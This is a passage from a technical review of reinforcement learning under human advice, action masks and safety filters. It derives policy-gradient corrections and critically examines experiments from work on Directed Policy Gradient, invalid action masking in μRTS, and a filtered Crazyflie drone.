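The corrections in the two-action example keep the agent's policy as it is and change how the algorithm treats the data. In *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2018) change the policy instead. They argue that policy gradient converges only if the executed actions come from exactly the distribution that the policy produces, so outside orders break convergence. They therefore feed the order into the policy. The agent then obeys it, and the executed action is still drawn from the distribution that the algorithm differentiates.

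They wanted the agent to be safe around people, because a user who can only reward or punish it afterwards cannot stop it from doing something harmful the first time. In *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), the same group extended the method to other advisers, such as a safety routine or a previously trained agent, and worked out part of its gradient.

### Multiplying the probabilities

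The adviser supplies a number $h(a\mid s)$ for each action. The network multiplies the agent's own probabilities by these numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^h_\theta(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,h(a\mid s)}{\sum_b \pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,h(b\mid s)}. \tag{11}$$

Suppose the agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the adviser gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.16, and after rescaling the agent samples from 0.21, 0.12 and 0.67. A directive puts 1 on a single action and 0 on the rest, so the agent must take that action. When the adviser has nothing to say, all the numbers are equal and the agent's own probabilities remain. (With 1 for every legal move and 0 for every illegal one, the product becomes the mask common in game-playing programs.)

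*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduced this product earlier, in 2013, for a person who labels the agent's actions right or wrong after the agent has taken them. If each label is correct with probability $C$, an action with $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones is optimal with probability $C^\Delta/(C^\Delta+(1-C)^\Delta)$, which is 94% for $C = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 2$. The agent turns the labels into a feedback policy and multiplies it by the policy it has learned from rewards, which is Bayes-optimal if the two sources are conditionally independent. With a simulated teacher who labelled every action correctly, this method scored 0.77 in a small Pac-Man game, on a scale where the unaided learner is 0 and the maximum is 1. The best of three rival techniques scored 0.58.

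Griffith and colleagues used a form of Q-learning, which can learn from an action no matter who chose it, so they only had to change how the agent acts. With policy gradient, the learning rule has to change too. Directed Policy Gradient takes the gradient of $\log \pi^h_\theta$ instead of $\log \pi_\theta$.

### The gradient under an order

Taking the logarithm of (11) and differentiating gives the score of the advised policy. The adviser's numbers do not depend on $\theta$, so $\log h(a\mid s)$ drops out:

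$$\nabla\log\pi^h_\theta(a\mid s) = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \nabla\log\sum_b \pi_\theta(b\mid s)\,h(b\mid s). \tag{12}$$

Plisnier and colleagues evaluate this in two cases. Under a directive for action $a^\ast$, the sum has only one nonzero term, $\pi_\theta(a^\ast\mid s)$, so the two terms in (12) are identical and the gradient is zero. The gradient vanishes because the advised policy takes $a^\ast$ with probability 1 whatever the parameters are. Under uniform advice, $h = c$ for every action. The agent's probabilities add up to one, so the sum is $c$ and its gradient is zero. Only the ordinary score remains, and the agent learns as if there were no adviser.

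Because the gradient is zero for directives, the method has the same effect as dropping the overridden steps from the policy update. A program can produce the same update without any multiplication by setting those steps' loss terms to zero. As with dropping steps, the decision to intervene must not depend on the agent's proposed action. Plisnier and colleagues meet this condition because their adviser gives advice before the agent chooses an action.

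Plisnier and colleagues give no proof for advice between these extremes. They report that the agent seems to find a local optimum in their experiments, possibly by a different path, and leave the analysis of the learning dynamics open. If the adviser's numbers depend only on the state, the policy gradient theorem applies, because $\pi^h_\theta$ is then a differentiable policy and the agent samples every executed action from it. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* for the same formula, with $h(a\mid s)$ as the probability that an action is safe. They conclude that training converges to an optimal policy when the safety information is perfect, but the theorem guarantees only that updates point in the right direction on average.

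The last term in (12) is also the average of the agent's score under the executed actions, so the method subtracts that average, as Han and Hu's score centering does. In the two-action example, if an adviser uses multiplication to shift the agent's action probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 0.75, the centered update of $+0.094$ is exactly the gradient of the return under advice.

How well the agent does once the advice stops remains an open question, and good advice can be a handicap at that point. Plisnier and colleagues consider one state where action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0, and a bad adviser who puts 0.99 on action 2. They point out that a policy gradient agent can become certain of action 1, in which case formula (11) leaves it certain despite the advice. By the same formula, a value learner that explores at random on even 0.1% of steps would take the bad action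 about 9% of the time.

However, the agent reaches that certainty slowly. A softmax agent that starts at even odds takes action 1, the good action, on only 1% of steps under this advice, and its gradient is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, compared with 0.25 without advice. To take action 1 on 99% of steps, its own policy must favor that action by 9,801 to 1. If the advice instead puts 0.99 on the good action, the agent takes it 99% of the time from the start, but the gradient is again 0.0099, so the agent learns little. If the adviser then leaves, the agent chooses between the actions at close to even odds.

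### A bad order in a two-state world

Plisnier and colleagues use a second small example to compare algorithms under a bad directive. In the first state, the agent can either take a reward of 1 or move to the second state for no reward. In the second state, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives −10. The best policy is to move on and take the 10. But the adviser always orders the −10 action in the second state, so an agent that moves on loses 10.

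Q-learning updates the value of moving on towards the best action value in the second state. If it has learned that the winning action is worth 10, it values moving on at $\max(10, -10) = 10$, more than the 1 it could take instead, so it keeps moving on to the forced loss. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken next and learns $-10$. Policy gradient uses the return that followed, which is also $-10$. If the policy chooses each action in the first state with probability 0.5, the gradient for moving on is $0.25 \times (-10 - 1) = -2.75$, and the agent learns to take the 1.

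The Q-learning half of the example needs an assumption the paper does not state. The agent can learn that the winning action is worth 10 only by taking it, and a constant order prevents that. If the order applies from the start and all estimates begin at zero, the estimate for the winning action stays at zero, moving on is worth $\max(0,-10) = 0$, and Q-learning also takes the 1. Q-learning falls into the trap if the agent explored the second state before the orders began, or if its initial estimates were optimistic.

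Policy gradient has found the best policy under the orders, but that policy may be wrong once they stop. The agent was given an order on every visit to the second state, so the gradient there was always zero and its own policy there is still random. Without orders, moving on would earn it an average of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 0$, less than the 1 it already gets. Moving on becomes the better choice only if the agent picks the winning action more than 55% of the time, and it now rarely visits the second state, so it has few chances to learn to do so. The Q-learning agent learned the value of the winning action while under orders, so it collects the 10 on the first episode without them. Which agent learned the better policy depends on whether the orders continue.

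The example also does not show that the product is better than plain overriding. With separate parameters for each state, ordinary policy gradient gives the same $-2.75$ in the first state, because that number depends only on the agent's free choice and the return.

### Seven hundred orders against ten thousand punishments

The main experiment of the 2018 paper takes place in Five Rooms, a grid of 29 by 27 cells with rooms connected by doors one cell wide. The agent starts in the top-left corner. It receives 100 for reaching the bottom-right corner and loses 0.1 for entering any other cell. It chooses among five macro-actions, four that each head for a particular door and one that heads for the goal. A macro-action that makes no sense in the current room moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The best route takes 54 steps and earns 94.6.

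A program playing the human ordered a particular macro-action on 5% of the agent's choices, or roughly 1,000 times over 1,000 episodes. For comparison, another policy gradient agent received feedback equally often, with a penalty of 5 for a wrong choice and nothing for a right one. Plisnier and colleagues found no detectable benefit from the penalties early in training ($p = 0.419$) and a slight one towards the end ($p = 0.007$). Orders led to much higher returns early on ($p \approx 0.001$) and the lead lasted to the end.

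The agent can benefit from an order even if it learns nothing at the step where it obeys. An order through the right door puts it closer to the goal, where its own next choices are more likely to earn the reward of 100, and those choices do get a gradient. But some of the early lead probably comes directly from the orders, since they also steer the episodes whose returns the paper plots. The experiment also has no agent whose actions are simply overridden, so it compares orders with penalties and cannot show that multiplying the policy by the advice was necessary. Plisnier and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to errors in the advice, but neither of their two experiments varies the setting that controls how often the simulated human's advice is correct.

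In the other experiment, the human intervened on every choice, then stopped for good after giving one agent 700 orders and the other 10,000 punishments. The agent that received orders ended up marginally better, and the paper presents this as an order-of-magnitude saving in human effort.

This result is hard to reconcile with the zero gradient. If the human orders every action, the gradient is zero at every step and the network's weights cannot change, so the agent should have known about as little when the orders ended as it did at the start. Either it learned the task alone after that, or the program differed from its description. The punished agent had spent thousands of steps on an altered reward, and its performance dropped slightly when the punishments ended. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much an agent learns from a single order.

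### A backup policy on a table

The 2019 paper includes the comparison missing from Five Rooms. In its Table task, a simulated robot on a square one unit wide has to find a charging station in the centre and dock at the right angle. It can go forward 0.005 units or turn 0.1 radians left or right, so even a direct approach takes about a hundred forward moves. The robot gets a reward of 100 for docking and a penalty of 50 for falling off the edge, and an episode lasts at most 2,000 steps.

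Two hand-written rules help the robot by giving it directives. A backup policy makes it turn whenever it faces an edge and is too close to it, and a heuristic makes it turn when it is near the station at the wrong angle. Plisnier and colleagues compared three agents: one without help, one trained with the product, and one whose actions the rules overrode while the gradient came from its own policy alone. The agent without help learned slowly, and the agent trained with the product did better than the one whose actions were overridden.

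The description of the overridden agent leaves unclear whether its log held the executed or the proposed actions. If it held the executed ones, as seems likelier, each forced turn that ended in a successful docking trained the robot to turn more. The network shares its weights across the table, so this tendency could spread to places where the robot should drive straight. None of the three agents was trained with the overridden steps left out. Such an agent would have had the same gradient as the winner, since every instruction on the Table was either a directive or neutral.

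The 2019 paper also tested softer advisers. In one test, a Double DQN, a deep variant of Q-learning, learned from the same experience as the policy gradient agent and advised it. This pair learned faster than PPO and two other actor-critic methods on the Table and on a smaller Five Rooms grid, and faster than the Double DQN alone early in training. The reported p-value for that early lead ($p = 1.9\times10^{-16}$ on the Table) comes from 320 data points, 40 consecutive episodes from each of eight runs. Episodes from the same run resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

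In another test, an agent trained on one grid advised a new agent on a grid with two doors shifted. Plisnier and colleagues added 1 to each of the old agent's probabilities, so even when it gave a move a probability of 1, its advice favored that move over each of the others by only two to one. The new agent learned much faster than one without an adviser. Relaunching the old agent on the changed grid worked poorly.

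### Does policy gradient need its own samples?

The claim that policy gradient converges only on actions drawn from its own policy is true only when the executed action is logged and treated as the agent's choice. Weighting the executed actions and recording the proposed ones each give a true gradient, though of different objectives, as in the two-action example. For replaced actions, Krasowski and colleagues also list the option of training on both the proposed action, with a penalty, and the safe action, with its actual reward.

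More recent work shows that an outsider can take over for long stretches without invalidating the gradient. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode into blocks, randomly assigns each block to an expert or the learner, and derives the gradient of the return under this shared control. The expert's blocks contribute nothing to the learner's score because the expert's probabilities do not contain the learner's parameters. This is the same zero gradient as under a directive, and it requires no knowledge of how the expert chooses.

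They also address how supervision ends, which the two-state example leaves unresolved. The algorithm trains the expert's share of control as a parameter and penalizes use of the expert, so the share falls to zero as the learner catches up. Until then, an added imitation term trains the learner on the expert's blocks. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in grid worlds and other visual tasks. Its PPO agent consults a vision-language model when it is uncertain and executes the model's suggestion. It leaves that step out of the PPO policy loss and learns to imitate the suggestion instead, with more weight on suggestions that turned out well.

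In a footnote to the 2018 paper, Plisnier and colleagues make the stronger claim that even PPO "diverges when the slightest amount of off-policy directives override its behavior". They say they found this in their own tests but give no task, numbers or learning curve. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) similarly says, in discussing Pac-Man agents, that overriding the agent's choices with rules does not work well for on-policy algorithms like PPO.

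Learning can diverge if a supervisor keeps forcing an action that returns $-10$ and the action is logged as the agent's choice. For a softmax policy with one parameter per action, each such step lowers that action's parameter in proportion to $10\,(1-\pi_\theta)$. An agent acting freely would take the action less and less, so these updates would become rare. When the action is forced, the updates continue and approach their maximum size as $\pi_\theta$ approaches 0, so the parameter falls without limit. PPO's clipping restricts the change within one batch, but the importance weight starts again at 1 in the next. In a neural network, the drift can also damage the policy in states where nobody interferes.

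"The slightest amount" is nevertheless too strong as a general statement. On the Table, Plisnier and colleagues describe the overridden agent as worse than theirs but do not say that it diverged, although that agent used plain policy gradient, not PPO. Yang and colleagues tested an agent whose shield rejected unsafe actions until the agent sampled a safe one, and which then updated as though it had chosen freely. With perfect sensors, their own method's return was 0.5% above that of unshielded PPO and 4.8% above that of the rejection-shielded agent. By these figures, the mismatch reduced the return by roughly 4%, averaged over three games with five seeds each. In a car-racing task, the rejection shield also led to 18% more violations than no shield.

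### Later uses of the product

The Brussels group moved away from policy gradient. In *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), a robot with only a camera learned to circle a room, guided by a policy that used proximity sensors. The robot's critics learned off-policy, so the learning rule did not have to include the product of the two policies. Using the product only to choose actions worked best, closely followed by using it for both acting and learning, though the averages come from only three runs.

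Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning in an Air Compressor Management Problem*, renamed the product Policy Intersection and combined it with Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy method. Formula (11) works only with a finite list of actions, but a compressor motor's speed varies continuously. So their program draws many candidate speeds from the learner's policy and picks one with a probability that depends on how likely the adviser is to choose it. Advice from several old controllers helped more than advice from one.

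Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the Five Rooms or Table experiments. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) reuse the formula for safety in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, applying it with PPO to an agent that crosses a city map by choosing which intersection to head for next. They multiply the probability of each route by a learned estimate of how likely the whole route is to be safe. Over ten seeds on the larger map, learning this estimate during training cut safety violations by 87% compared with the same agent without a shield.

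Their smaller map is also relevant to the footnote about PPO. There, the environment forces the agent to repeat its previous move with probability 0.3 at each step. Because the policy chooses routes, these forced moves count as part of the environment. Despite these frequent overrides, the shielded PPO agent converged quickly to an optimal policy.

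## Masks on illegal moves in a strategy game

Programs that play strategy games have to restrict the agent at almost every step, because most of the actions the network can output are illegal at any given moment. Its fixed set of outputs must cover every action that could be legal at some point in the game. In Dota 2, an online battle game, that comes to 1,837,080 actions, including purchases the player cannot afford.

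Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied the problem in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, produce units and fight. An action consists of a unit, something for it to do, and details such as a direction or a target. On a 24 by 24 map, the network picks a unit by choosing one of 576 cells, but usually only the base and one worker can act. A random pick is therefore legal 0.35% of the time, compared with 12.5% on a 4 by 4 map. An illegal pick wastes the step, so an untrained agent on the large map rarely does anything that could earn a reward.

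Invalid action masking removes the illegal actions before the agent chooses. The network outputs a number called a logit for each action, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Before the softmax, the program replaces the logit of every illegal action with a huge negative number such as $-10^8$. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the agent never picks an illegal action, and the legal ones keep their relative odds. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the result is the same as multiplying the probabilities of legal actions by 1 and illegal ones by 0, then rescaling, as in (11).

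### With and without the mask in the gradient

Huang and Ontañón illustrate the effect on learning with one state, four actions and a reward that is always 1. All four logits are equal, so the unmasked policy gives each action a probability of 0.25. The third action is illegal, and the masked policy picks each of the others with probability 1/3. Suppose the agent takes the first action. The program can compute the score from the masked policy or from the unmasked one:

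$$g_{\text{mask}} = (0.67,\,-0.33,\,0,\,-0.33), \qquad g_{\text{naive}} = (0.75,\,-0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.25).$$

Huang and Ontañón call the version on the right naive masking. The program applies the mask when it samples an action but not when it computes the update.

"A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms" proves that the update computed from the masked policy is a true policy gradient. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, so the masked policy is still differentiable. The policy gradient theorem therefore applies, as it does when advice is built into the policy, provided that legality depends only on the state. The update follows the gradient of the return that the agent earns with the mask in place.

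Naive masking breaks the on-policy assumption because it samples actions from the masked policy but computes the score from the unmasked one. Averaged over the three legal actions, $g_{\text{mask}}$ is zero, as an average score should be, while $g_{\text{naive}}$ is $(0.083,\,0.083,\,-0.25,\,0.083)$. With naive masking, a constant reward of 1 therefore lowers the illegal action's logit, and a constant reward of $-1$ would raise it.

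Hou and colleagues work out the difference in general. If $L(s)$ is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to legal actions, then for any legal action $a$

$$\nabla\log\pi^{\text{mask}}_\theta(a\mid s) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{L(s)}\sum_{b\ \text{illegal}}\nabla\pi_\theta(b\mid s). \tag{13}$$

They conclude that the naive gradient is valid because it both improves the masked policy and lowers the probability of illegal actions. However, the algorithm multiplies (13) by the estimated advantage, so the naive update lowers that probability when the advantage is positive and raises it when the advantage is negative. The two effects do not add up to the gradient of one fixed objective.

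The formula suggests another reason why naive masking can work. Its right-hand side does not contain $a$, so it acts like a baseline error. With an accurate critic, the advantages under the masked policy average to zero in every state, and so does the difference between the two updates. The naive update then points in the right direction on average. Early in training, the critic is inaccurate, so the difference does not average to zero. PPO adds another mismatch because naive masking also computes the clipped ratio from the unmasked probabilities.

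### Harvesting on four map sizes

Huang and Ontañón compared the two versions on a simple task in μRTS, harvesting resources as fast as possible. The agent earned a reward of 1 each time a worker picked up a resource and another 1 when the worker brought it to the base. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. They trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four random seeds each, and counted the task as solved when the average return over ten episodes reached 40. The mask covered only the choice of unit and of attack target, so the agent could still pick an impossible direction, for example.

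The table gives the share of training that each version needed to solve the task and its return at the end of training. The last column shows how agents trained with the correct mask performed after the mask was removed.

| Map | Solved, correct mask | Solved, naive mask | Return, correct mask | Return, naive mask | Return, correct mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.7% | 11.7% | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
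| 10 × 10 | 11.1% | 14.0% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 11.5% | 30.6% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 18.4% | 49.1% | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Naive masking slowed learning more as the share of illegal actions grew. It took slightly longer to reach a solution on the smallest map and more than two and a half times as long on the largest. It also changed the policy much more from one update to the next, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify the difference between two probability distributions. PPO relies on small policy changes, so Huang and Ontañón expected naive masking to cause problems on harder tasks.

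On the smallest map, though, the naive agents scored highest by a wide margin. They learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side, which the agents with the correct mask did not do. Huang and Ontañón do not explain why. The larger policy changes may have led to more exploration, but this is a guess, since the result comes from four seeds on one map.

### The full game

A year later, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Gym-μRTS*. They trained PPO agents to play complete matches against other programs on a 16 by 16 map, where a single unit's action has about 50 million possible combinations. They report that correct masking was clearly better than naive masking in the full game, and note that the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark for teams of agents, uses the naive version.

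For each variant, Huang and colleagues picked the best of four training runs and had it play 100 games against each of 13 opponents, so the win rates describe the best runs rather than typical ones. This weakens the comparison, but the result still fits the trend in the harvesting task.

The effect also depended on how much of the action the mask covered. Masking only the type of action, such as "move" or "attack", had little effect, while masking the details too improved play considerably. The best agent, which combined the full mask with varied opponents and a different network architecture, won 91% of its games after about 63 hours of training on one machine.

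### Taking the mask away

Correct masking gives the gradient of the return with the mask in place, so it does not guarantee that the agent will play well without the mask. The update to an illegal action's logit is exactly zero, so the agent does not learn to avoid that action.

This matters more on larger maps. Suppose every cell has its own logit, all logits start equal, and only two cells contain units that can act, one of them a worker. Training raises the worker's logit and lowers the other unit's by the same amount, until the masked policy picks the worker 98% of the time. The odds between the two are then 49 to 1, but the illegal cells' logits haven't changed, so the worker's odds against any one of them are only 7 to 1. Without the mask, the agent would pick the worker 33% of the time on a 4 by 4 map, which has 14 illegal cells, and 1.2% of the time on a 24 by 24 map, which has 574.

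Huang and Ontañón's agents did better than that, presumably because their networks share weights between cells. They chose an empty cell about 150 times per episode on the largest map but still earned 17.4 of the 40 points. They earned 33.5 on the smallest map.

Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with twice as much training and got different results. Without the mask, agents trained with correct masking earned a little on the 4 by 4 map and nothing on the others, while naively masked agents still earned roughly 30. With the mask, the correct version again solved the task soonest, after 3% to 7% of training, but its final average return was 34, compared with almost 40 for the naive version on most maps. The two studies used the same game and algorithm, with four seeds each, so the disagreement suggests that implementation details matter about as much as the choice of mask.

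The agents that did best without the mask were trained with another variant. Hou and colleagues multiplied each update by an importance weight, the action's unmasked probability divided by its masked one. This weighting cannot give the correct gradient for the unmasked policy, because the masked policy never makes an illegal move and the data therefore don't cover the outcomes of such moves. But it can teach the agent to avoid them. Early in training the weight is far below PPO's clipping range, so only actions that turn out well contribute to the gradient. The resulting updates raise the probabilities of those legal actions and lower those of the illegal ones.

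Dependence on the mask is a practical concern outside games too. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) use masks to stop an agent from assigning work to broken machines. They argue that an agent trained this way never learns the constraints and needs an external mask for as long as it runs. They therefore also test a version that gives illegal actions a negative gradient, so that the network learns the factory's fixed rules itself.

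### Agents trained without a mask

Sometimes no mask is available during training. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of building design, where checking whether a change is permissible may take long simulations. The usual substitute is a penalty for each illegal action. Reboul and colleagues consider this a poor way to learn the rules because it mixes a fixed fact, whether an action is allowed, with a noisy reward. They study the case where legality depends on the sign of a linear score over $d$ known features and each attempt reveals the exact score. In that case, an agent that never tries an action it can already infer is illegal makes at most $d$ mistakes.

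Penalising illegal actions worked poorly in μRTS on all but the smallest map. Huang and Ontañón tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per illegal action. On the 4 by 4 map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored the full 40 points. On the three larger maps, none of the penalties produced an average return above 1. Most of the penalised agents there learned to choose units that could act, but they hardly ever harvested anything.

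In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) describe one way that learning to avoid illegal actions can do damage, which they call valid action suppression. Suppose, for example, that an agent is in a corridor with a staircase at the far end. "Descend" is illegal everywhere in the corridor, so each time the agent tries it there, the update makes it less likely. The network uses many of the same weights for the corridor and the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has reached it. When the agent does arrive, it almost never tries "descend", the one action that would take it further.

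The illegal action doesn't need an explicit penalty. If it only wastes a step, it is worse than the best legal action, and its advantage is negative.

Their theorem covers policies whose logits are linear in the features $\phi(s)$ that the last layer of the network receives. Suppose action $a$ is illegal in every state visited so far and legal in an unvisited state $s^\ast$, and all $n$ actions start out equally likely. After $T$ updates with step size $\eta$,

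$$\pi_T(a\mid s^\ast) \le \frac{1}{n}\,e^{-K_T}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau<T} \eta\,\phi(s^\ast)^{\!\top}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\big]. \tag{14}$$

$K_T$ grows as long as the features of $s^\ast$ overlap with those of the visited states. Each term of the sum contains $\pi_\tau(a\mid s)$, the action's probability in the visited states, which is also falling. If $s^\ast$ has the same features as the visited states, each update lowers the logit in proportion to the remaining probability, and the probability falls roughly as $1/T$. Zabounidis and colleagues describe the result as exponential decay in the number of updates, but that would require the terms to stay constant.

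Entropy bonuses, which reward the agent for keeping its choices varied, do not prevent the problem. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that these bonuses provide no direct update in a state the agent has not visited, and counteract the suppression only once the agent gets there.

The main experiments used Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which five to eight are typically legal at any moment. Illegal actions have no effect and no penalty. The agent can descend only from a ladder, after killing eight monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending in states where it was legal fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps (an appendix instead reports a fall to below 0.1% within 100 million). It stayed under 1% for more than 100 million steps and recovered once the agent had reached enough ladders. In MiniHack, a dungeon game where an illegal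 action cost 0.01, the probability of opening a door when that was legal fell from 9% to below 0.1%. With a mask, both probabilities stayed high.

In these games, suppression mostly slowed learning. Agents trained on Craftax for a billion steps, so they had time to recover, and masks raised the final return by only 4% to 13%, depending on the network. In a simpler version of the game, masks made almost no difference or slightly lowered the return for two of the three networks. On MiniHack, agents with a recurrent network reached the top score after 29% of training without a mask and after 16% with one.

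The unmasked agents sample every action from their own policy, so suppression occurs even when the on-policy assumption holds. The policy gradient theorem concerns the states that the agent visits and does not guarantee anything about its behaviour in other states.

Masked agents avoid suppression but, again, depend on the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the masked agents' return on Craftax fell from between 30 and 46 to $-0.9$ when the true mask was unavailable. This drop may exaggerate the dependence, because the test used predicted masks and these agents had no trained predictor. The agents' underlying policy gives clearer evidence, since it assigned "descend" a probability of 30% to 50% in states where that action was illegal.

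One remedy is to train the same network to predict which actions are legal, using the true mask as the target, and to rely on those predictions when the true mask is unavailable. The training gives extra weight to the errors that would change the agent's choices most. With the network that earned the highest returns on Craftax, an agent trained this way scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predictions. An agent trained without any mask scored 43.9.

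## Safety filters on a drone and other robots

Masks work on a finite list of actions, but a drone's commands are continuous. Each rotor can produce any thrust within a range. Engineers therefore often place a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action $a$ against a model of the robot. It lets safe actions through and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one:

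$$\Phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{a'\ \text{safe in}\ s}\ \lVert a' - a\rVert^2. \tag{15}$$

An action counts as safe only if the robot can still avoid every violation afterwards. A drone flying at full speed one metre from a wall has not hit anything, but it may no longer be able to stop in time.

A model predictive safety filter checks this by simulating the next moments of flight. It searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the proposal and respects every limit, even if the model is off by as much as a set margin. The sequence must end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely. The filter executes only the first command, then repeats the search at the next time step.

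### Why the executed action has no usable density

With continuous actions, the score comes from a probability density instead of a probability. This calculation fails when a filter maps many proposals to the same executed action. Suppose the policy draws a thrust from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the filter caps thrust at 1. Half the proposals exceed the cap, so the executed thrust is exactly 1 on half of all steps. No finite density can give a single value a probability of one half.

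Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, call the result a "Dirac-like" structure on the boundary of the safe set. In this one-dimensional example, a programmer could still calculate the probability of hitting the cap, but there is generally no formula for this probability when a robot has several motors and limits that depend on the state.

Using the executed thrust in the bell curve's formula gives the wrong update. The score for the mean is the action minus the mean, divided by the variance. In the example, this score averages $-0.40$ instead of zero, so a constant reward shifts the agent's thrust, down if the reward is positive and up if it is negative.

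Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased if the algorithm takes the score at the proposal and the advantage at the executed action:

$$\nabla J_{\text{filtered}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A(s,\Phi(s,a))\big]. \tag{16}$$

The proof starts with a slightly smoothed filter that maps different proposals to different executed actions. The density of the executed action is then the density of the proposal times a factor that does not contain $\theta$, so both have the same score. Letting the smoothing shrink to zero gives (16). This is the gradient of the return under supervision, as in the two-action example when the agent records its proposals.

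### Training a drone with its filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO to fly the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with a model predictive safety filter. For each step, their program stores the state, the proposed action, and the next state and reward that result from the executed action. PPO needs the proposed action because its importance weight compares the new and old policies' densities at the stored action, and the proposed action is the one the old policy drew.

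Off-policy methods may store either the proposed action or the executed one, since they can learn from an action no matter who chose it. But a critic trained only on executed actions learns nothing about unsafe ones, so its learning targets must use safe next actions. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues warn that filtering the action with the highest predicted value does not generally give the best safe action, because the nearest safe action may be worse than one further away. They recommend searching the safe set for the action with the highest predicted value instead.

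In the main simulated task, the drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, receiving 50 commands per second. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying close to the moving target, so the maximum return was 250. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so tracking the target perfectly would have taken the drone out of bounds.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made three changes to ordinary PPO training. They filtered the agent's actions, subtracted a penalty of $\alpha\lVert a-\Phi(s,a)\rVert^2$ from the reward for each correction, and started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. For comparison, they trained agents without a filter, some of which lost $\beta$ points for each step outside the limits. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

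| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Roughness of commands, with filter | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, $\beta = 0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
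| All three changes, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The largest effect was that violations during training almost disappeared. The remaining 0.2% occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter's search would always have a solution. No agent violated the limits in the tests with the filter on.

The gain in tracking was smaller. The best filtered agents scored 7% more than ordinary agents without a penalty, but less than 2% more than ordinary agents with the best violation penalty. The standard deviation across runs and starting points was about 14 points, several times the difference between the filtered agents and those with the best penalty.

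Training every combination of the three changes showed what each contributed. Filtering removed most of the violations, safe resets made learning faster, and the correction penalty raised the return and made the commands smoother. Ordinary agents needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as agents with filtering and safe resets. However, a training step with all three changes took about five times as long as an ordinary one, because the filter solves an optimisation problem at every step. In this simulator, ordinary training would therefore reach 200 in about half the time. The saving in steps matters more on a physical robot, where each step takes flight time and a violation can cause a crash.

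Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie with controllers they had trained in simulation. Each controller made five flights, all with the filter on. The controller trained with all three changes and $\alpha = 1$ averaged 316.1 out of a possible 375 points, while the ordinary one without a penalty averaged 263.5. An ordinary controller with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7 and gave smoother commands. The penalty therefore achieved most of the 20% improvement without a filter during training, but that controller broke the limits on 14% of its training steps, compared with 6% for the one trained with the filter.

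### Flat regions, dependence and chattering

The table also shows how much an agent can come to depend on its filter. The agents with the highest return, 214.1, scored only 31.2 when the filter was off. Equation (16) maximises the return with the filter on, so the agent has little incentive to keep its proposals within the limits.

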